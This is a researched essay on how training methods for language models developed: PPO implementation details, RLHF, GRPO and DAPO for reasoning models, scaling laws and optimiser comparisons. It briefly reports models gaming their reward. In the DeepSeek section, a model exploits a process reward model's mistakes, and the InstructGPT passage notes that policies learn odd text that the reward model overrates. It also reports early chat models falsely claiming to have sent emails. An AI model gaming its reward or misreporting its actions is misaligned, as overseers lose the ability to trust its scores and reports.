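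Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017. It became the standard method for several years. An earlier method of theirs, TRPO, used an expensive calculation to stop any single update from changing the network's behaviour too much. PPO replaced this with a simple limit. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

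min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A]

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and c is usually 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing.

PPO scored better than TRPO, and most people credited the clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read OpenAI's code and found nine further choices that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, normalised the network's inputs, lowered the learning rate during training and used different starting weights. None of these choices is specific to PPO, so they could also add them to TRPO. They tested on three simulated robots and trained at least 80 networks for each score.

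| Method | Two-legged walker | One-legged hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO as released | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping, best extras | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extras mattered at least as much as the published idea, whether we remove them from PPO or add them to TRPO. On the walker, PPO beat TRPO by 501 points with the extras and trailed it by 56 without them, so they account for its whole lead. By the same calculation, they account for 79% of the lead on the hopper and 60% on the humanoid. Adding them to TRPO instead closes only 52% of the gap on the walker, but takes TRPO far past PPO on the humanoid.

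Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and searched for the best set of extras to use without it. The result matched ordinary PPO on the humanoid and came close on the hopper, but was 13% worse on the walker. They also found that even with clipping, the largest values of ρ regularly exceeded the limit. The new and old networks are identical at the start of each update, so ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, which can already overshoot.

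Two years later, ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) listed what a programmer would have to match to reproduce OpenAI's results: 13 details for any task, nine for Atari games, nine for robots, five for networks with an LSTM and one for a special kind of action. One is a constant of 0.00001 in the training method, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention and users can't change in the code's settings. Common software libraries use 0.0000001 or 0.00000001.

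Even versions of the official code produced very different results. On the Atari game Breakout, the version behind the 2017 paper scored about 275, a 2018 version scored 114 and the 2020 version scored 409. A researcher who tested a new idea against the 2018 version could have claimed a large improvement that would have disappeared in a comparison with the 2020 version.

### From comparisons to ChatGPT

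Robots and games come with a score, but a helpful answer doesn't. Paul Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by showing people two short clips of a simulated robot or game and asking which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r such that

probability that people prefer clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The first network then trained on those scores by reinforcement learning. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula.

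OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In the 2020 study, people preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The study had therefore already shown InstructGPT's main result, that tuning can matter more than size, on one narrow task.

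InstructGPT extended this in 2022 to whatever users asked for. Contractors wrote about 13,000 model answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the tuned model's answers to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. OpenAI then ran PPO against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitation had produced. Without such a penalty, the model tends to learn to write odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

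The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. These figures measure which answers people liked, not how many facts the models knew. OpenAI reported that tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, so a lack of compute can't explain why the tuned models took two more years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

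Part of the work was again in the code. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examines OpenAI's 2019 program for learning from preferences and describes important details that people often overlook.

ChatGPT also depended on framing the task as a conversation. In a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman explained that a model like GPT-3 continues whatever text it gets, so it might follow a question with more questions. The instruction models had to continue text in a helpful way, which he thought confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. Everybody had some idea of how a helpful assistant should behave in a conversation, so with the chat format the labels became more consistent, and so did the model.

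Some faults took little data to fix. Early versions of the model generated false claims that they had sent emails or called taxis. Schulman recalls that roughly 30 example responses explaining what the model couldn't do were enough to correct this across many cases.

Schulman told Patel he thought outsiders could have come fairly close to making ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tuning service if it had offered GPT-3.5. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, rather than one round of training on human-written answers, because a model has trouble fitting text unlike anything it would write itself. When he guessed that a team with full hindsight could have built ChatGPT in 2018 or 2019, he was assuming that the team already knew this.

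### Reasoning models

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model does much better on word problems if the prompt includes a few examples with the working written out. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the largest PaLM model's score on a set of grade-school maths problems from 18% to 57% without further training.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned this into a training method, STaR, two months later. The model writes out its working for many problems, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer, train the model on them and repeat. When the model fails, they show it the answer and ask for working that leads to it. In the reinforcement learning formula, a right attempt has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has 0, so the model learns nothing from wrong attempts. A model with six billion weights solved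 10.7% of the grade-school problems after this training, compared with 5.8% after training to give answers directly.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It solved 79.2% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought but didn't publish the details of the method.

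Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version that September. R1-Zero, the more surprising of the paper's two models, started from DeepSeek-V3 before any tuning for conversation. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to give its reasoning before its answer. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for following the template, but did not show it how to reason or score the reasoning itself.

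For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them. The advantage of an answer was

A = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), otherwise resembles PPO.

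Each training step used 32 questions, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer, or to 86.7% when its most common answer out of several was scored. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% for a single answer. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more checking and backtracking, although the reward had no term for length.

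PPO would have needed another large network, the value model, to estimate from a half-written answer how well it would turn out. That is difficult when the second half may revise the first. PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how far back credit reaches. Information that arrives n tokens later counts λ^n as much. Most public versions of PPO set λ to 0.95, as Engstrom and colleagues did for their robots. This does little harm with a robot, which gets a reward at every step, but a written answer gets its reward at the end. Information that arrives 100 tokens later counts only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, as much, so the credit given to early tokens depends almost entirely on the value model's guesses.

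DeepSeek tested this on maths problems with a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, but almost as well when λ was 1. A team could have had the right idea, used a respected program with its default settings, and concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't work for long reasoning.

### What DeepSeek tried first

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports two failed approaches. One was the process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. It seemed a sensible way to find where an answer went wrong, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general and to judge whether a given step is right. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human ones were too slow to produce. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, so the scoring model had to be retrained repeatedly.

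The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's Go programs had used to explore possible moves. DeepSeek split answers into parts and searched over the ways to continue. But a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and when the team limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. The search also relied on a value model to choose among branches, and the team couldn't train one that was accurate enough.

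DeepSeek says these failures don't prove that either method is useless. The failures help explain the delay, since both methods give the model more guidance than R1-Zero had, and it was natural to expect more guidance to help.

The same applies to the usual practice of training on human examples first. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow. After training on these examples alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, almost 19 points below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. A round of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages raised it to 79.8%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, notes that DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last stage, when the reasoning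 was already solid.

### Were earlier base models too weak?

Somebody could have written R1-Zero's reward rule in an afternoon at any time since the 1990s. The usual explanation for why it took until 2024 or 2025 to work is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, and earlier models almost never solved hard problems.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. The same happens if all 16 are right. With a success rate of p, the chance that a question is of any use is

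1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

| Success rate on the question | Chance that the 16 answers differ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model that solves one problem in a thousand wastes more than 98% of its attempts. DeepSeek-V3 started at 15.6% on AIME. At that rate most attempts are useful, although the rate varies a lot from problem to problem.

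DeepSeek's early trials also support this. The team first used a model with seven billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive instead of more accurate. The recipe worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

However, the paper also reports a counterexample, in which DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had been trained heavily on mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version, and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, against 4.6%. So a model with seven billion weights can be enough if it has already been trained on the right material.

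DeepSeek chose that model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so critics couldn't argue that it had picked up its reasoning from o1's answers on the web. DeepSeek admits that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Alibaba's model could still have learned from ordinary worked solutions, which textbooks and forums had supplied for years.

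A weak model can also practise on easier questions. STaR trained a small model this way in 2022 and nearly doubled its score, but only to 10.7%. The best version of the explanation seems to be that the recipe would have worked on the models of 2020 to 2022, but too little to impress anyone.

This explanation is less convincing for the years after that. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two years before o1. GPT-4 could already solve most grade-school problems. If it was strong enough, OpenAI had a suitable model for much of that time. We can't be sure, because nobody has published the result of running R1-Zero's recipe on the original GPT-4.

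DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, the model it started from. A lack of compute is therefore a poor explanation for the last two years. Any company that could afford to train the base model could also afford the reinforcement learning, at least for a run whose settings it already knew. Finding those settings was harder, as the first teams to copy DeepSeek discovered.

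### DAPO: from 30 points to 50

Researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME with this model, but the researchers got 30% using GRPO as published. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised their score above DeepSeek's and gives the score after each one.

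| Version (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers that ran out of space | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 |
| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's result on the same model | 47 |

The first change left answers that hit the maximum length out of the loss, and added six points. Previously, the program had cut these answers off and marked them wrong, which penalized good reasoning for being long. The third change brought back a milder penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to its full size at 20,480.

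The upper clipping limit matters because PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With c at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. Common choices can therefore become certain quickly while rare ones gain little. In the plain run, the 16 answers to some questions became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one unchanged. If the limit held exactly, a useful token would then need 16 rounds instead of 22 to climb from 0.01 to 0.5.

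GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, it barely penalized long stretches of gibberish. Weighting every token equally corrects this. The change added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable.

The last change added the most. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more questions. Those questions stop contributing, which leaves fewer useful ones in each batch and makes the updates noisier. The team kept drawing new questions until every one in the batch had both right and wrong answers. This took more sampling, but the run needed fewer steps, so the total time hardly changed.

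They also had a language model rewrite each problem to have a whole number as its answer, because a program that compares formulas makes mistakes. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new answer was the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

The individual gains are less certain than the total. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in the answers but none of the luck in training. The table gives no range for repeated runs, so the gains of one or two points could be noise. Each change might also have added more or less at a different stage. But the total rise from 30 to 50 is too large to dismiss, and all of it came from changes that kept the main idea the same.

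We also can't conclude that DeepSeek had made the same changes. *DAPO* suggests that the R1 paper may have left out critical details, and the first version did omit most of the settings. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that for the first stage of R1 proper, DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10, fifty times the usual value. The probability of our example token could then rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one round. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial, because a low limit discards the gradients of many tokens and a very high one can make training unstable. The two teams probably ran into the same problem, and they raised the limit by different amounts.

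Watching the reward wouldn't have revealed much of this. In most of the DAPO team's experiments, the reward rose steadily regardless of the settings, and the final reward on the training questions often had little to do with accuracy on new ones. The team also had to track the length of the answers and the variety of the model's choices. They report that small differences in data or settings can grow over many rounds, because each round's model generates the next round's training data. They also found that changes they had good reason to expect would help often didn't.

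### Which choices matter in larger runs

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's most valuable change for throwing away the hardest questions. If a question has a 1% success rate, all 16 sampled answers will be wrong 85% of the time, so DAPO usually discards it and trains mainly on questions of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes taking more samples where a question needs them, and the two methods can work together.

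*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of a rare correct answer to a hard question, which adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO. Its experiments are much smaller than DAPO's, using models with four and eight billion weights and answers of at most about 4,000 tokens.

Small tests of this kind are cheap, but the best choice in a short run may not be the best in a long one. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported a study of this problem that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each recipe's results with an S-shaped curve:

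score = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and R_max is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Lowering C_mid saves compute, while raising R_max allows scores that the old recipe could not reach with any amount of compute.

They found that the choice of loss function and the precision of the arithmetic in the last layer could change R_max. Precision matters because one program writes the answers and another trains the model, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The ratio ρ is then wrong before training has changed anything. How to average the loss over tokens, how to normalise the advantages and which questions to use mostly affected how quickly a run approached its limit.

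On that evidence, some of DAPO's 20-point gain may come from faster learning, and a longer run of the plain version might have recovered those points. The DAPO table can't show how many, because it gives a single score for each version instead of a training curve.

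## Ideas that show their worth only in large models

A researcher can get every setting right and still reject a good idea because the experiment was too small. Some methods do worse than their rivals on a small budget and better on a large one. Others look like a big improvement in a small test, but the improvement shrinks or disappears as the model grows.

### Where two methods cross

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so researchers subtract an estimate of the lowest possible loss and study what is left, the excess loss. Over a wide range of training compute C, the excess loss roughly follows a power law:

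excess loss = a × C^(−α)

The constant a sets the level of the excess loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that loss falls as compute grows. When α is 0.1, using ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the excess loss.

Now let a new method have the constants b and β. The two methods are equally good when

a × C^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

which gives a crossing point at

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

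If we count compute in multiples of a first small experiment, a and b are the two methods' excess losses in that experiment. Suppose the new method starts with twice the excess loss but has an exponent larger by 0.05. Then C* is 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, so the new method does better only after compute has grown about a millionfold. Those 20 doublings would take ten years at the pace since 2010 and 33 years at the earlier pace. The table uses exponents of 0.10 and 0.15.

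| Compute, relative to the first experiment | Old method's excess loss | New method's excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Someone who stopped at a thousand times the first budget would have seen the new method lose every comparison, but by a margin that shrank from 100% to 42%. A team that trains both methods at several sizes, rather than just one, can compare the slopes and suspect a crossing long before it happens. Predicting where the crossing will happen is much harder. If the exponents differ by 0.06 instead of 0.05, it comes after about a 100,000-fold increase in budget, and if they differ by 0.04, after a 34-million-fold one.

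It is often more useful to compare methods by the compute they save. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method trained with C. From the two power laws,

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. A larger β makes the gain scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with compute. In the example, the new method needs about 100 times as much compute as the old one at the start, and about a tenth as much after a billionfold increase in compute.

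### The Transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence for gains of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one part at a time for an older or different version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most parts changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A gated activation function called SwiGLU reduced it by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and AdamW by 1.67 compared with gradient descent with momentum. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%. Moving the normalisation from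 after each block to before it gave the largest reduction, a factor of 1.87.

Multiplying such gains overstates the total. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part does worse in a modern network than it did among the other old parts, so swapping parts one at a time makes each new part look more valuable than it is.

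Small gains therefore couldn't explain a factor of 22,000. To test whether any gains grow with model size, the researchers trained a family of Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and a family of LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They also trained an older-style Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

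The two Transformers have almost the same slope, so the improvements since 2017 give about the same gain at every size tested. The LSTM's slope is clearly flatter. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times at a harder target of 2.5. Extending the lines to 2017 levels of compute gives a gain of about 77 times. This is plausible, since Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 times, and another group 20 to 50 times for somewhat smaller runs.

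With these exponents, 1 − α/β is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. If we put the fitted constants, 39.7 for the LSTM and 86.2 for the Transformer, into the crossing formula, the lines meet at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, but LeCun's digit network of 1989 used far less, about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. If the lines are even roughly right, a team that built a Transformer in the early 1990s would have found it no better than a recurrent network, and possibly worse.

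Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that the compute trend among notable models had reached by 2023, although the largest runs used far more. At that level, the total gain over an LSTM is a factor of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare shares of the logarithm of the total, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of it. At 10^16 FLOP, they think all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a factor of only about 20.

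### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on 40 tokens per weight. At that ratio, training a Transformer with 29 million weights takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times larger, so a small error in a slope produces a large error in the extrapolation. They varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much safer than the estimate of 3,360 times.

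The LSTM may also have been tuned less well than the Transformer, since far more people have tuned large Transformers than large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues started from a respected 2017 recipe for LSTMs but removed dropout because this lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings they kept, such as passing gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time, might be equally out of date. However, the models processed only 128 tokens at once, and longer texts might have favoured the Transformer, which has direct access to any earlier word.

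They ran no experiments on the choice of training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000.

When gains depend on scale, the measured pace of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. If a lab trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year, its measured efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer of the same size doesn't grow at all. A forecaster who measures progress against an old method can therefore find rapid algorithmic progress in a period with no new inventions.

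### How to split a budget between weights and data

The 3.7-fold gain came from correcting a mistake. Training a Transformer with N weights on D tokens takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model and little text or a smaller model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the best split in many small models and fitted power laws to it. They found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, quote the conclusion that people drew: "big models may be more important than big data".

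In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and got exponents of about 0.50 for both. By their rule, a model trained with 100 times the compute should have ten times the weights and learn from ten times the text, which keeps the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per weight at any size. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per weight. For the same compute, the new rule gives about 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens. To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion weights, and it beat larger models that had used similar amounts of compute.

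Two groups later worked out what had gone wrong in Kaplan's 2020 result. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result with models of 5 million to 901 million weights, then corrected the problems one by one. The table shows the exponent for the best N on two collections of web text.

| Version | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
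|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It takes about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out of the count greatly understated the compute small models used.

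Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises slowly from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many of the small models should have stopped training by then, so they needed extra text to get through it. The batch size (the amount of text in each training step) was also the same for all models, which left the small ones with only a few hundred steps.

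All three faults distorted the results of small models much more than those of large ones, which changed the slope of the line. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different detail, the learning-rate decay, but correcting it lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Pearce and Song mostly blame how Kaplan counted weights, since he left out the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. They used DeepMind's formula for the loss to simulate 20 models of the sizes Kaplan had used, left the embeddings out of the count as he had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with fewer than five million weights and got 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

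In Porian and colleagues' runs, a very similar correction closed less than half of the gap. The groups disagree partly because they set out to explain different figures. Kaplan's raw fit was 0.88, which Porian and colleagues reproduced, and his 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size.

Kaplan's rule was wrong, but it did almost no harm at the sizes Kaplan could test. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much compute developers would have wasted by following it exactly, if DeepMind's law is true.

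| Training compute | Compute used under Kaplan's rule, relative to the best split |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 times |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 times |

A developer who compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference. The mistake became expensive only in runs the size of GPT-3, which few people could afford to repeat with a different split.

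But small runs could have revealed the mistake to someone who knew what to look for. Porian and colleagues recovered DeepMind's exponent using at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP for any single model, about a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Unlike Kaplan, they knew which answer to aim for. Chinchilla's formula may not be final either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised one that usually predicts runs outside the fitted range better. In one test it cuts the error for the runs furthest outside that range from 9.8 to 1.6, but in another only from 2.5 to 2.3.

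### Gains that fade

The crossing formula also applies to methods that lead in small tests but fall behind at larger scale. Suppose a new method cuts the excess loss by 5% in a small test but has an exponent smaller by 0.01. It loses its lead after compute grows about 170-fold, roughly the gap between a university experiment and a modest commercial model.

A gain that fades is hard to tell from one that was never real. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published Transformer variants in one shared codebase at Google, with a standard model of 223 million weights. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either made small changes, such as new activation functions and normalisation, or made the model slower or gave it more weights. Several other helpful variants came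 from people who had worked in the same codebase, which suggests that a method's success depends partly on the code around it. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was right.

They kept the training settings the same for every variant, reasoning that a useful change should work without special tuning. Starting weights and learning rates had affected whether earlier ideas worked, so this strict test probably rejected some good ones.

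In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer designs and models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, only two designs were reliably better. The best raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other was HybridNorm, but at three billion weights its training broke down in all three attempts, at about the same point. They did not tune the training for each design, so HybridNorm might have worked with a different recipe.

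The loss wasn't always a reliable measure of quality either. One design replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its test score was 16 percentage points lower.

### Are new optimisers really faster?

Most developers still use AdamW as their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, although many papers have claimed that a rival trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimisers, AdamW and ten rivals, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

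Much of the advantage claimed for AdamW's rivals came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had used AdamW with the settings of a small GPT-3 model, and Wen and colleagues made that version up to twice as fast by tuning only its learning rate. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best rivals, such as Muon, treat a layer's weights as a table and adjust the whole table together, whereas AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. These rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest.

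The inventors of an earlier optimiser, LAMB, also claimed that it beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when each training step used a very large batch. But *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that Adam, after careful tuning, reached a loss of 1.277, lower than LAMB's 1.342. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some simple optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient beat AdamW with large batches on small models, but lost that advantage at 720 million weights.

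Three months after Wen and colleagues, another group reached a different conclusion about Muon. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. To get this result, they changed the learning rate and weight decay according to fixed rules as the layers became wider. When they used the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

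Wen and colleagues tuned their smaller models directly but extrapolated the largest model's settings from them, so the gain they measured may have faded partly because those settings were imperfect. A small imperfection is enough, because if loss falls with compute C as C^(−α), a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues point out that α can be as low as 0.05 for language models if the lowest possible loss isn't subtracted first. A model whose loss is 2% higher because of a poor learning rate then appears to have wasted about 40% of its compute, which is as large as the whole advantage in dispute.

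Later results suggest that both groups were partly right. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon again gave a gain of only about 10% at 1.2 billion weights. A modified version gave 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW at eight billion weights, though both runs used hand-picked settings. Moonshot AI had already trained the trillion-weight Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, so at least one developer thought the gain worthwhile at full size.

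### Cheap inventions, expensive gains

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives evidence that people could have found the most valuable ideas without huge computers, even if those ideas show their worth only in large models. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper took.

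| Innovation | Compute for the paper's experiments |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| SwiGLU activation (2020) | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP |

The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they only made the same calculation run faster or solved a similar practical problem.

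Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about dangerous AI. He wanted to know whether governments could slow the invention of better algorithms by limiting compute. He judged that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and also about half if nobody could use more than eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

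Some innovations fit under the cap on operations but not the cap on hardware. Testing a method for spreading a model over thousands of chips, for example, takes few operations but requires the chips. By Barnett's figures, only about a third of the innovations fit under both caps.

Barnett's result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because they measured different things. Barnett measured how much compute it took to demonstrate each idea and gave every idea the same weight, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute each idea saved. Demonstrating the Transformer took little compute, because it was already far ahead of the LSTM at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but most of its benefit came later, in much larger runs. Under a strict cap on compute, people could still have invented it but would have gained much less from it.

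The caps are also generous by historical standards, since eight H100s provide far more compute than a researcher had in 1995. Training GPT-2 took thousands of times as much compute as training the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but their models were already big enough to show that the Transformer's slope was steeper.

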